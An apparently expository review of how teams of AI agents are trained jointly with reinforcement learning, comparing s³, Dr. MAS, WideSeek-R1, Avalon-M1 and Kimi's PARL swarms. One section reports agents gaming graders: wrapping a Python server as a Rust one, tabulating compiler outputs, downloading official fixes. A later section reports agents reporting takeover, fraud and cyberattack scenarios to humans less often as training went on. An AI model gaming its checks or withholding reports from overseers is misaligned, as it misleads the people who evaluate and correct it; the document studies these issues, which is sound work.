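The s³ team beat best-of-four by 9.4 points, or 172 successes to 154 out of 192 attempts. This difference is suggestive but not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was 7.3 points and was significant after the same correction. The lead fell to half a point with eight agents and disappeared with sixteen, because independent search rarely fails with that many agents. Communication mainly let smaller teams perform like larger ones, with four communicating agents nearly matching six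 independent ones.

Joint training accounts for only part of the lead. The team was already 3.1 points ahead before reinforcement learning began, and its messages hardly changed afterwards. Agents kept using the two sentence patterns from the scripts about as often as before. Without demonstrations, the team did no better than best-of-four. The number task is therefore much better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a way of communicating.

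Removing messages lowered performance by 19 points, and agents with messages had nearly 50% less overlap in the rooms they visited. But the 19-point drop overstates the benefit of messages, because the silent team started from a model that had learned to search with them. Without messages, its agents tended to choose the same first door and did badly when the exit was behind another. Solo-trained agents, which by chance spread almost evenly over the three doors, beat the silent team by ten points, so the benefit of messages over a good independent search is closer to nine points.

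Individual rewards worked as well as the team reward here. An agent can earn its own reward by finding the exit, and its teammates' reports help it do so. A developer therefore needs the team reward most when an agent's work helps only others.

Jha and colleagues trained each version only once. Their six test attempts per problem show how much results vary during testing, but not how much they would vary between training runs. Such variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 93% to 13%, but it could explain a lead of nine points.

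### A $50 version of the number task

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, has since obtained a similar result on the number task by training four copies of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its guide, *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), estimates that the example takes about five hours on two H200 chips and costs roughly $50. The guide's first author, Ben Burtenshaw, put the cost at about $20 in a post quoted in 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report.

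The results appear in a Japanese summary, oaoage's *TRL* (2026). Over 75 updates, the average success rate rose from 6.6% in the first five updates to 82.3% in the last five. The tokens generated per team fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. The trained model also solved 26 of 32 problems it had not seen in training.

The guide also compares training with giving an untrained team more tries. With eight tries at each problem, the untrained team solved 37.5% of the problems, using about 103,000 tokens per problem. This is close to what the best-of-N formula predicts when a single try succeeds 6.6% of the time. By the same formula, the untrained team would need about 25 tries and about 330,000 tokens per problem to match the trained team's success rate with one try and 8,000 tokens. It would also need a way to recognize the correct answer.

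The main figures come from a single run. In another run, with Hugging Face's training library, the model solved 60.9% of the unseen problems after 50 updates. The experiment also lacks a matched solo test, because one agent cannot do the task alone. According to 智东西, later instalments will compare teams with single agents on equal budgets, using tasks that one agent can complete.

### Dr. MAS: when agents have different jobs

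The four agents in s³ do the same kind of work, so one average score suits them all. *Dr. MAS*, by Feng and colleagues, is meant for teams of specialists and normalizes each agent's scores separately. This gives specialists fairer feedback and makes training more stable.

One of their teams answers questions by searching. A verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence, a search agent looks for it, and an answer agent writes the reply. Suppose five teams attempt a question, four succeed with a score of 1, and one fails with 0. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.4. Three of the successful teams never called the search agent. The fourth called it once, and the failed team called it three times. The search agent's four actions then receive these advantages:

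| Normalization | Failed team, each of three actions | Successful team, one action | Average squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over all agents together | −2.00 | +0.50 | 3.06 |
| For the search agent alone | −0.58 | +1.73 | 1.00 |

The last column matters for stability. Feng and colleagues show that, apart from a correction they expect to be small, the average squared size of an agent's update is proportional to

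(variance of the agent's scores + (agent's mean − common mean)²) ÷ common variance

This ratio is about 3 in the example. It grows when an agent's average is far from the team's, or when its scores vary much more than the team's. Normalizing per agent keeps the ratio at 1. Very large updates can undo earlier learning. In the search experiments, using the common average caused frequent spikes in update size, and Dr. MAS removed most of them.

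The next table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts. The mathematics team has one agent that solves problems and one that checks the solutions. Where there are two figures, the first is for agents that share weights and the second for agents with separate weights.

| Task and model | Single agent, GRPO | Team, ordinary GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 56.8 / 57.5 | 59.0 / 61.1 |
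| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 57.8 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5 | 34.8 / 34.5 | 36.7 / 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1 | 41.5 / 28.0 | 42.5 / 43.8 |

Feng and colleagues report relative gains over ordinary GRPO of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Much of the search gain comes from one failed GRPO run, in which the 7-billion-parameter team with separate weights learned to stop calling its search agent and its accuracy fell to 28.0%. Excluding that comparison, the relative gain in search is about 5%.

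The comparison with a single agent is more relevant to whether joint training is worthwhile. Dr. MAS teams beat the trained single agent in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 6 points in mathematics. In search, they led by more than 4 points with the smaller model, but by only 0.4 and 1.7 points with the larger one. Part of the mathematics lead may come from extra work at test time, because the checker can send a solution back for another round. Ordinary GRPO was riskier. Both of its search teams using the larger model did worse than the single agent, so a developer who tried this standard method might reasonably have concluded that joint training didn't work.

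### WideSeek-R1: training compared with organization

A trained team can beat a trained single agent just because its work is better organized, so measuring what training adds also requires untrained versions of both. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) include all four in *WideSeek-R1*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as both lead agent and subagents, with a flat advantage for the whole team. The lead agent can start up to ten subagents at a time. They also trained a separate copy to work alone, using the same data and search tools.

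The test was WideSearch, a set of 200 requests for tables of facts, half in English and half in Chinese. The main score, item F1, combines the share of returned table cells that are correct with the share of required cells that the system found.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1 | 28.1 | 8.0 |
| Team | 31.2 | 40.0 | 8.8 |
| Team's lead | 11.1 | 11.9 | 0.8 |

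Before training, the team led the single agent by 11.1 points. After training, it led by 11.9, so training helped both by similar amounts. On seven sets of ordinary factual questions, the team's lead shrank from 3.0 points to 2.0. Most of the team's advantage here thus came from its organization, which a developer can get by prompting.

Training still made the prompted team much better. When the team grew to ten subagents, the trained version kept improving while the untrained version got worse, perhaps because its lead agent could not reconcile the subagents' conflicting reports. Training may therefore help larger swarms even more.

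Xu and colleagues also tried using the trained model for only part of the team. Using it for just the lead agent or just the subagents raised item F1 by similar amounts, and using it for both worked best. This suggests that training only the lead agent misses some of the benefit. The experiment didn't test this directly, however, because the model had learned both roles together before the researchers separated them.

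The trained team used far more turns than the trained single agent, averaging 91 per task compared with 7, although the single agent could have taken 50. There was no best-of-N test with the same total number of turns. Each trained system produced a fully correct table in less than 1% of attempts.

Training took about 3,000 H100-hours, or around four days on 32 chips. Rollouts took up nearly 90% of the time in each training step, mainly because the program had to wait for the longest ones. Xu and colleagues stopped subagents from creating their own subagents because allowing it had severely destabilized training.

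### From small models to leading laboratories

Such experiments can show that joint training causes coordination. In the number task, the teams had the same starting model, tools and number of practice attempts. Changing who received the reward raised the result from 12.5% to 93.2%. The Hugging Face run makes it less likely that this was due to chance in one training run.

These experiments do not show that joint training would be worthwhile at a leading laboratory, which could instead prompt a much more capable model. The agents in the number task already had instructions to share their numbers and wait for everyone else's. A 0.6-billion-parameter model follows such instructions badly, so training it produces an enormous gain, but a frontier model could probably do the task from the prompt alone. WideSeek-R1's gain of 8.8 points over the same team before training is more useful to a laboratory,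 though it too comes from a small model with plenty of room to improve.

Training on long tasks would also take more tokens and time. In the number task, 200 updates with 256 team attempts each make 51,200 attempts, which would total about 1.9 billion tokens if every agent used its full allowance. If a 100-agent team wrote five million tokens per attempt, the same number of attempts would take 256 billion. If an attempt lasted three hours and every update waited for fresh attempts, 200 updates would take 25 days no matter how many chips the laboratory had. A developer could use fewer attempts or let rollouts overlap with updates, but none of these experiments tests whether joint training still works under those conditions. Avalon-M1 comes closer to that scale, although Zarov and colleagues did not compare it with a single agent trained on the same tasks.

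## One large training run: Avalon-M1

Avalon-M1 is a test of joint training on tasks that take hours. Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model, about 70 times the size of the larger model in *s³*, to act as both the lead agent and every subagent it delegates to. They had several orders of magnitude less compute than frontier laboratories spend on reinforcement learning, so the scale of their run falls between that of the small experiments and what a leading developer would attempt.

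### How the teams work

Each attempt starts with only the lead agent, which reads the task, writes a plan and hires subagents. It gives each subagent a role such as "Data Engineer", a job description and a set of tools. It can hire and fire until the task ends, with at most eight subagents at once. Avalon's subagents usually stay for the whole task, edit the same files and message one another, whereas each subagent in the plastic-bag example sends back one report and is finished.

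The agents communicate mainly through a message board with channels for different topics. An agent can receive a channel's posts in full, see only a snippet of each, or mute the channel. This choice affects how much of the agent's context the posts take up. Agents can also send private messages and keep longer documents in a shared archive. A message waits until the recipient's next turn, so it never interrupts work in progress.

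Any agent can also look up everything a teammate has read or written. Jha and colleagues point out that this makes gains harder to interpret, since a team might do well only because one agent can effectively see everything.

### The training recipe

Before reinforcement learning, Zarov and colleagues fine-tuned one of Nvidia's base models on 38,374 examples generated by another model, GLM-5.2. They kept this set small so that the model would begin with few fixed behaviors and explore more.

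They then made 200 updates using tasks from 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own tools and grader. About a third of the environments involve software, such as rewriting the Redis database in the programming language Rust. Others cover science, finance, medicine, office work and games. The training program favored environments where scores had recently been changing, and tasks where earlier attempts had differed most.

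For each task, the program set a hiring limit between zero and eight and ran 16 attempts under that limit. In a fifth of attempts, the limit was zero and the lead agent worked alone. The program compared each team's total reward with the total rewards from the other 15 attempts, then used the result to give every agent on the team the same advantage.

There were a few exceptions to this flat advantage. A malformed tool call brought a penalty only for the turn that contained it, and the program ignored passages in which an agent repeated itself endlessly. In trading and betting tasks, the advantage came from a different formula:

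advantage = (wealth^β ÷ group average of wealth^β − 1) ÷ β

Here wealth is the team's final money divided by its starting money, and β is 0.2582. A bankrupt team receives −1/β, or −3.87, before scaling. That is also the lowest advantage GRPO can give with 16 attempts. Using the logarithm of wealth instead, a standard way to discourage ruinous bets, would give a bankrupt team an advantage of minus infinity.

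Teams also lost reward if they hired fewer agents than their limit allowed, so the model didn't have to discover that hiring was useful. It still had to learn whom to hire and how to divide the work.

### Why a time limit makes parallel work pay

A reward for the final result does not by itself favor parallel work. Suppose each of 16 teams has to write a program that passes 100 tests, and each team's lead agent can use four subagents. In one team, the lead agent writes nearly all the code while the subagents wait, and the program passes 12 more tests every hour. Another team spends half an hour dividing up the work and then gains 30 tests an hour. If both teams can work until they finish, both pass all 100 tests and earn the same reward.

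Avalon's training stops every attempt at a time cap and counts the reward collected so far. With a two-hour cap, the team that works in parallel passes 45 tests and the other passes 24, so training reinforces the division of labor. With a half-hour cap, the result reverses because the parallel team has only just finished planning. Zarov and colleagues raised the cap from two hours to just over five over the course of training, which gave teams longer to make up for the time they spent organizing themselves.

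This method needs tasks that a grader can score before they are finished. The share of tests passed, trading profits and points in a game all work well as scores. A proof or a research report is harder to use, because a half-finished one may have no value. If the cap cut off all 16 attempts before any earned a reward, the model would learn nothing from that group.

The incentive is also weaker than a direct reward for speed. In a typical update, 35–50% of attempts ran until the cap. The rest finished before it, and finishing even sooner would not have increased their reward.

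The caps apply to modelled time, because real time on a shared cluster depends on how many other requests are waiting, which is unrelated to how well a team organizes its work. In their evaluations, Zarov and colleagues assume that a model reads 15,000 new tokens a second and writes 50, and they add the measured running time of tools. An agent that reads 30,000 tokens, writes 3,000 and runs a 40-second test therefore uses 2 + 60 + 40 = 102 seconds of modelled time.

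Each agent has its own clock. A new subagent's clock starts at the lead agent's current time. If an agent receives a message sent at a later time than its own clock shows, its clock moves forward to the time of sending. Waiting does not itself add time to an agent's clock. The attempt's time is the latest time on any agent's clock, which is the length of the critical path.

### What the attempts cost

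Zarov and colleagues began with a batch size of 200 and raised it to 900 late in training. These figures count groups of 16 attempts, which is consistent with the last seven updates using about 101,000 attempts (7 × 900 × 16 = 100,800).

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Groups per update | 200 | 900 |
| Attempts per update | 3,200 | 14,400 |
| Time cap | 2 hours | just over 5 hours |
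| Average length of an attempt | 1.3 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Team-hours per update | about 4,200 | 36,000 |

The number of team-hours needed for each update rose almost ninefold. The total depends on when the batch grew, but the run took at least 0.7 million attempts and fewer than 2.9 million. If the batch stayed at 200 for the first half of training and then rose steadily, the run took about 1.2 million attempts and 2.5 million team-hours. The number task in *s³* took 51,200 attempts, each a tiny fraction as long.

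A full team of nine agents working until a five-hour cap would use 45 agent-hours. If each agent wrote continuously at 50 tokens a second, the team would produce 8.1 million tokens. Few attempts can have come close to that total, because agents spend time waiting and running tools, and most hiring limits were below eight.

Using several agents seems to have increased the number of training tokens less than using long tasks did. Teams made up 80% of attempts and produced about 90% of the training tokens. The average team attempt contained about 2.25 times as many tokens as the average attempt by a lone agent, and the whole run used about twice as many as the same number of lone attempts would have. A laboratory that already trains single agents on five-hour tasks might only have to double the number of tokens to train small teams on them, but teams of a hundred could need many more.

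### Continuous rollouts and stale data

If each update had waited for its own batch to finish, the run would have taken about 29 days even with unlimited chips, because the slowest attempts nearly always reach the cap, which averaged about three and a half hours.

General Reasoning's training software, Beowulf, avoids this by starting new groups continuously. Each update uses the groups that have finished since the previous update, and unfinished attempts continue under the new weights. If updates came every hour, a five-hour attempt would contain text from five or six versions of the model.

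Some of the data is therefore stale, meaning that the model has changed since it wrote the text. Beowulf corrects for this by weighting each token by

min(probability under the current weights ÷ probability when written, 5)

If the model gave a token a 10% probability when writing it and would now give it 30%, the token counts three times as much. The limit of 5 stops a few tokens from dominating an update. This correction reduces the harm from stale data but doesn't eliminate it. Zarov and colleagues set no limit on how old an attempt could be, and training still worked.

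The same chips alternate between running the agents and updating the weights. The agents stop writing during an update, but their tools keep running, so a program can continue to compile. Beowulf moves the agents' cached contexts to ordinary memory so that most agents can resume without reading everything again. Only 12 billion of the model's 120 billion parameters are active at a time, and the update has to use the same ones, so Beowulf also records which parts of the model handled each token.

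Leading laboratories already need much of this infrastructure to train single agents. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents on 10,000 AI chips, with 3 trillion parameters and a context of one million tokens. That is 25 times Avalon's parameter count and almost eight times its context length. A developer could extend such a system to train teams of agents instead of building one from scratch, though this would still take work.

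### Repairing the environments

Each attempt also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer in which the agents can run code without affecting anything else. During training, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories for environments. Many of these fixes closed loopholes that let a team score well without doing the task. They checked 10,000 to 100,000 attempts every one to three days and found many of the loopholes only because the model had used them.

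The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was showing the agents part of the reference solution, for example in an error message. Other loopholes took some ingenuity to exploit. One team that had to write a Redis server in Rust wrote a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. In a task to build a C compiler, an agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output of every practice program and stored the outputs in a table. This scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt.

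When the researchers blocked one way to get the answer, agents often found another. Some software-repair tasks came with the project's full history, including the official fix. After the researchers removed the later versions from that history, agents in 24 of 66 attempts downloaded the project or the fix from the internet. Those attempts had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers could not always block the internet entirely, because many tasks need it to install software.

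A flat advantage makes such loopholes worse, because one agent's cheating raises the advantage of everything its teammates wrote. However, most of this repair work would also be necessary for single agents. Teams most clearly added work in 24 environments, which needed fixes because agents sharing a sandbox interfered with one another's files or submissions.

### What the teams learned

The flat advantage changed how the teams organized themselves. In the software-building environments, lead agents began hiring more "lead engineers", and such roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. A lead engineer made about twice as many tool calls for production work as each of the other subagents, and the others read its record 15 times as often as they read one another's. Early in training, 71% of opening plans divided a program into components and gave each to a different agent. By the end, 36% did,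 and 49% had one agent build the program while others tested and reviewed it.

The share of teams in which one agent reviewed another's work also rose, from 40% to 67%. In one mathematics task, the lead agent identified a possible gap in a proof, a reviewer confirmed it with a counterexample, and the team submitted a different proof that earned full marks. Hiring, planning and reviewing changed in similar ways on benchmarks not used in training, so the model had learned more than how to handle particular tasks. Zarov and colleagues did not test how much each change contributed to the scores.

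Larger teams spent more of their time coordinating. The share rose from 12% of working time with one subagent to 30% with eight. The amount of code grew roughly in proportion to

(number of subagents)^0.41

so eight subagents wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, which gives a factor of nearly four. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and the lead agent's own contribution probably makes the growth look slower than it was. Still, the pattern helps explain why eight hires were often no better than two.

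### Scores and controls

The average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% after fine-tuning to 51.8% after the 200 updates. This average combines the scores of lone agents with those of teams of up to two, four and eight hires, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better teamwork.

At the end of training, the model averaged 48.7% when it worked alone, 52.8% with up to two hires, 53.2% with four and 52.3% with eight, so two hires were enough to get nearly all the benefit. The eight-hire team beat the lone agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

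Zarov and colleagues also ran two controls on 14 of the benchmarks. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. In the other, eight agents worked separately and a copy of the model picked one of their answers (best-of-N with an imperfect judge). The table gives scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Alone | Two hires | Eight hires | Alone, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
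|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (olympiad proofs) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (hard-to-find facts) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
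| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (software changes) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

Most of the team's gain over a lone agent came from using more tokens. The most striking gain was on olympiad proofs, where an agent scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight hires. A lone agent given as many tokens as the team scored 38.8%, so the extra tokens account for almost all of that gain. Across all 14 benchmarks, giving the lone agent equal tokens recovered about nine tenths of the gain. It recovered about four fifths on the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the lone agent, a selection that favors the team.

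Teams did best on work they could divide and then combine. On JobBench, the eight-hire team scored 4 points higher than the single agent with the same number of tokens, and almost 12 points higher than the eight separate agents. Separate agents did better than teams at finding obscure facts, where one lucky search is enough if the judge recognizes the answer.

Eight hires did not help on the coding benchmarks. The score on the software-change test fell from 27.5% to 23.5%, a difference of two tasks, since the test has only 51 tasks and the model attempted each once. On Terminal-Bench, the score fell by six tasks out of 89. In a simulated season of sports betting, the lone agent lost about 4% of its money and the eight-hire team lost 23%.

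Two models that had not trained with Avalon's harness did worse in it as teams than alone. With eight hires, Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia made from the same base model as Avalon, lost 2.7 points on average, and Inkling Small, a larger model, lost 5.2. Avalon gained 3.6. This is some evidence that training taught Avalon to use a team, but Zarov and colleagues note that the other models may only have had trouble with an unfamiliar harness. Both of those models also scored higher alone in a different harness, and a developer who relied on prompting would choose a harness that suited the model.

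### Similar scores in less time

Speed was the team's clearest advantage. On 12 benchmarks, the eight-hire team scored about as well as the lone agent with equal tokens, in about a third of the time. On one olympiad problem, the team took 48 minutes and the lone agent took 132. The team was faster because its agents worked in parallel. On most benchmarks, only 26–50% of its tokens were on the critical path, while a lone agent writes all its tokens in sequence. The eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long as the team because the judge had to wait for the slowest one and then read all eight attempts.

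The team usually wrote four to eight times as many tokens as a lone agent that could stop at any time, and took 0.7 to 2.6 times as long. The team was a poor choice for short tasks. On medical questions that took less than three minutes, the eight-hire team needed three times as long as the lone agent.

In another test, the agents had a fixed time to research a DRACO question before the lead agent wrote the report. The team did worse than the lone agent with three minutes but better with five, ten or twenty. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours, teams with two or four hires overtook the lone agent after about 24 minutes. Their final leads were only 0.7 and 1.3 points, and the team with eight hires finished slightly behind the lone agent.

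Most of these times come from the modelled clock, in which every agent generates 50 tokens a second no matter how many are running. On a busy server, nine agents could slow one another down and lose some of that advantage.

It is also unclear how much of the speed came from joint training, because all the comparisons use the trained model and a prompted team can also work in parallel. To find out, Zarov and colleagues would have to measure how long the same teams take to reach the same score before and after training.

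### A weak signal and a missing comparison

Zarov and colleagues give three reasons why the learning signal was weak. Episodes were long, sometimes running to millions of tokens, so the advantage reinforced many actions that had nothing to do with the result. Several agents shared each score, which added the noise that the additive model describes. The batch also had to cover many environments. At the start of training, it had 200 groups for 147 environments, so the average environment contributed between one and two groups to an update. By the end, the average was about six.

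Larger batches helped by averaging out some of the noise. Even 900 groups were well below what Avalon-M1's developers call the critical batch size, beyond which adding more data to each update brings little further benefit. They doubt that large batches alone would be enough for teams of hundreds of agents.

The run has no matched single-agent version because Zarov and colleagues did not have the compute to train a second model to work alone in the same environments. Jha and colleagues did this with small models. A laboratory would want this comparison before changing its training methods. By the token shares above, the same compute would have covered about twice as many attempts by single agents, and a model trained on that many attempts might have scored as well as Avalon's teams.

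Jha and colleagues also criticize the study for not separating the effects of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The rise from 46.3% to 51.8% happened after fine-tuning, so it can be separated from fine-tuning's effect. But the score before reinforcement learning is an average over lone agents and teams, so it doesn't show how large the team's lead already was.

Joint training doesn't seem to have ruined the model's ability to work alone. As a single agent, Avalon beat Nemotron 3 Super on 17 of 18 benchmarks. It may have helped that the model worked alone in a fifth of its training attempts.

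### A decline in reporting to humans

The run may also have made the model less safe. Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, from update 50 to update 200, in three invented situations that were not part of training. In one, agents could take control from a committee of humans. In another, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report for a product that could catch fire. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack so that the group would get credit for an impossible task.

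The model almost always refused to do harm. None of 2,400 agents took control from the committee, at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign, and no agent joined the attack. Agents reported the problem to humans less consistently, as the table shows. The figures for the takeover and the cyberattack are shares of 30 runs, and those for the safety report are shares of engineers who refused to sign and also told the regulator.

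| Situation | Update 50 | Updates 165–170 | Update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 100% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Cyberattack | 77% | 0–3% | 0% |
| Falsified safety report | 68% | 36–38% | 53% |

In the first two situations, reporting fell and stayed low. In the third, it returned to 68% at update 190 before falling to 53%, and the change from the first version to the last is not statistically significant. The agents usually still recognized the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97% or more of runs up to update 180, but in only 70% at update 200. For the last three versions, the agents urging the attack ran on a different version of the model, so those results are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

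Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team. They did not test this explanation, but they plan to try rewarding agents for reporting problems. The explanation does not depend on the reward being shared, so the same decline could occur in a single agent trained only on its results. A matched single-agent run would have helped here too.

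Training with a shared reward did not make the model more cooperative in general either. In one game, each of eight players chose between a small guaranteed payoff and a larger one that required at least six players to cooperate. The share of agents that tried to cooperate fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents talked more about the risk of depending on others, though their reasoning did not become more openly selfish. In Avalon's training tasks, teammates always shared the same reward, so the model had little practice deciding whether to trust agents whose interests might differ from its own.

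The decline in reporting would require a developer to do more safety testing and perhaps more training before release. Humans could also monitor the message board, since the harness records what the agents write to one another. The developer would then rely less on agents to raise the alarm, but a person or another model would have to read thousands of messages from teams that work for hours.

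## Laboratory reports: Kimi trains the lead agent, DeepSeek rewards the team

Two Chinese companies have described how they train swarms built on their own large models. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, trains only the lead agent. DeepSeek rewards the performance of the whole team, but doesn't say which agents learn from that reward. Their reports contain fewer controls than the studies of small models, but their models are much larger, and Moonshot's swarm is a product that people use.

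### Training only the lead agent

Moonshot's K2.5, released in early 2026, has about a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active at a time. Its Agent Swarm mode has one lead agent and up to 100 subagents. *Kimi K2.5* calls the training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL.

The lead agent has the usual search, browsing and coding tools, plus one tool that creates a subagent from a name and a written role and another that assigns it a task. The subagent works in its own context and returns a single message. Since creating a subagent is a tool call like any other, training can make the lead agent more or less likely to create one.

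The subagents run on fixed checkpoints saved earlier in the model's training, and the training program treats their reports only as observations. The lead agent's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for its group of attempts, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The program also skips tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model generated them. Moonshot found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

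Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is that credit is ambiguous, because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which subagents did well. Freezing the subagents prevents training from reinforcing the Bangladesh subagent's mistake when the lead agent catches it and still answers correctly. The second is that training all the agents together can be unstable. Frozen subagents stay the same while the lead agent trains.

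Freezing the subagents still leaves noise in the lead agent's estimate, because in the additive model their luck affects it whether or not they are learning. If the search engine returns nothing useful to the Kenya subagent, a good plan gets a lower advantage. The lead agent can therefore still learn the wrong lessons, although the frozen subagents cannot.

Moonshot begins training with small subagents and later replaces them with larger ones. The early attempts therefore take less compute, while the lead agent is still learning basic skills such as how to divide a task. The lead agent has to adapt when its subagents change, but Moonshot decides when to change them.

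### Temporary bonuses for delegating

The lead agent's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × creation bonus + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished + task score

The task score measures the final result. The creation bonus is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the lead agent settles into doing everything itself. This can happen because a model that is new to delegating does it badly at first. But the bonus can also encourage what Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, where the lead agent creates many subagents without dividing the work sensibly. The second term discourages this by rewarding subtasks that the subagents complete.

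*Kimi K2.5* does not give the two weights. The table uses made-up numbers to show how the terms work early in training. Both weights are 0.2, the superfluous subagents finish 10% of their subtasks, and the useful ones finish 90%.

| What the lead agent does | Chance of success | Task score only | With creation bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
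| Creates superfluous subagents, then works alone | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Divides the task among subagents | 30% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

When the task score is the only reward, training favors working alone. Adding a bonus for creating subagents makes it most rewarding to create them without really delegating work. Adding the second bonus makes real delegation the most rewarding choice.

Moonshot gradually lowers both weights to zero, so by the end the lead agent delegates only if that improves the task score. Lowering the weights also keeps a lead agent from collecting both bonuses indefinitely by handing out trivial subtasks.

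Moonshot also chose training tasks that suit a swarm. They involve searching many independent sources, following several lines of reasoning, reading long documents or downloading many files. The prompts don't tell the model to work in parallel, but a single agent would struggle to finish within the step limit. Accuracy on the training tasks and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

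### Counting critical steps

The limit on steps applies to the critical path. Moonshot divides an attempt into stages, and in each stage the lead agent either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. The length of the attempt is then

critical steps = sum over all stages of (lead agent's steps + slowest subagent's steps)

Suppose the lead agent takes one step to plan, one to start three subagents and one to merge their reports. The subagents take 6, 8 and 20 steps. Planning counts as 1 critical step, research as 21 (1 to start the subagents plus 20 for the longest run) and merging as 1, for a total of 23. The table compares this with other ways of doing the same work.

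| Who does the research | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The lead agent alone | 36 | 36 |
| Three subagents taking 6, 8 and 20 steps | 37 | 23 |
| The same three plus a fourth taking 5 steps | 42 | 23 |
| Three subagents taking 11, 11 and 12 steps | 37 | 15 |

If the limit were 30 critical steps, the lead agent working alone would run out before it finished, while every swarm would finish with steps left. The most evenly divided swarm would have 15 left, enough to check doubtful findings. Zhang treats critical steps as a form of credit for the lead agent because they distinguish useful parallel work from padding.

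The fourth subagent in the table brings no improvement, but it isn't penalized either, because the measure doesn't include the total amount of work. A developer who also wants to save tokens has to penalize token use separately. The measure also counts every step equally, however long it takes. Eight 40-second tests take longer than 20 five-second searches, but they count as less than half as many steps.

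### What the swarm gained

Moonshot compared the swarm with the same model working alone. BrowseComp questions require hard-to-find facts as answers, and WideSearch, the test used for WideSeek-R1, requires tables of facts. Scores are in percent.

| Test | One agent | Swarm | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| BrowseComp, with context management for the single agent | 74.9 | 78.4 | 3.5 |
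| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| Moonshot's internal swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

Most of the gain on BrowseComp came from avoiding a full context. In the first row, the single agent failed automatically if its work outgrew the 256,000-token context. A swarm rarely has this problem because each subagent has its own context and returns only a report. A single agent can also avoid it by deleting its history whenever the context grows too long, and this crude method recovered about 80% of the swarm's gain. The WideSearch comparison doesn't include a single agent that does this. The internal test favors swarms by design, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words.

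The swarm was also faster than the single agent on WideSearch, and its advantage grew with the target score, from about 3 times as fast for an item F1 of 30% to about 4.5 times for 70%. However, the launch post for *Kimi K2.5* reports the saving in critical steps and then converts it into time. Users would see the full speedup only if steps take similar amounts of time and the servers can run all the subagents at full speed.

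None of these comparisons includes a swarm whose lead agent was not trained with PARL. The gains therefore combine the effects of training and organization, and organization accounted for most of the team's lead in WideSeek-R1. Moonshot's showcase also relied partly on prompting. The lead agent had to analyze 24 hours of video-game footage in 32 files, and it created one subagent per file. In its recorded reasoning, it cited a file with instructions to use parallel subagents for large videos.

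### Later Kimi releases

In April 2026, Moonshot released K2.6, which can run a swarm of up to 300 subagents taking up to 4,000 steps in total. According to Kimi's announcement, the limits for K2.5 were 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. A swarm at both limits would average 13 steps per subagent, down from 15, so K2.6 allows more subagents but not more work by each. This suits tasks that split into many small, separate pieces. In one example from Kimi, 100 subagents search in parallel for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches, and they have little reason to communicate with one another.

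The swarm's lead in accuracy stayed small. K2.6 scored 86.3% on BrowseComp as a swarm and 83.2% as a single agent with context management. In July, Kimi (2026) reported 90.4% for K3 with a context of one million tokens and no context management, and did not mention a swarm. Each new model working alone beat the previous model's swarm on BrowseComp within a few months. A laboratory that mainly wants accuracy on such tasks may therefore gain more from improving the model than from training the swarm. Speed is the stronger reason to use a swarm for search.

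Moonshot probably still freezes the subagents. The launch posts for K2.6 and K3 do not describe how it trained their swarms, but Kimi's help pages *Agent Swarm Capabilities* (for K2.6) and *Agent Swarm* (for K3) name PARL as the method. In K2.5, PARL meant training the lead agent with frozen subagents. The name is only weak evidence, because Moonshot could have kept it after starting to train the subagents.

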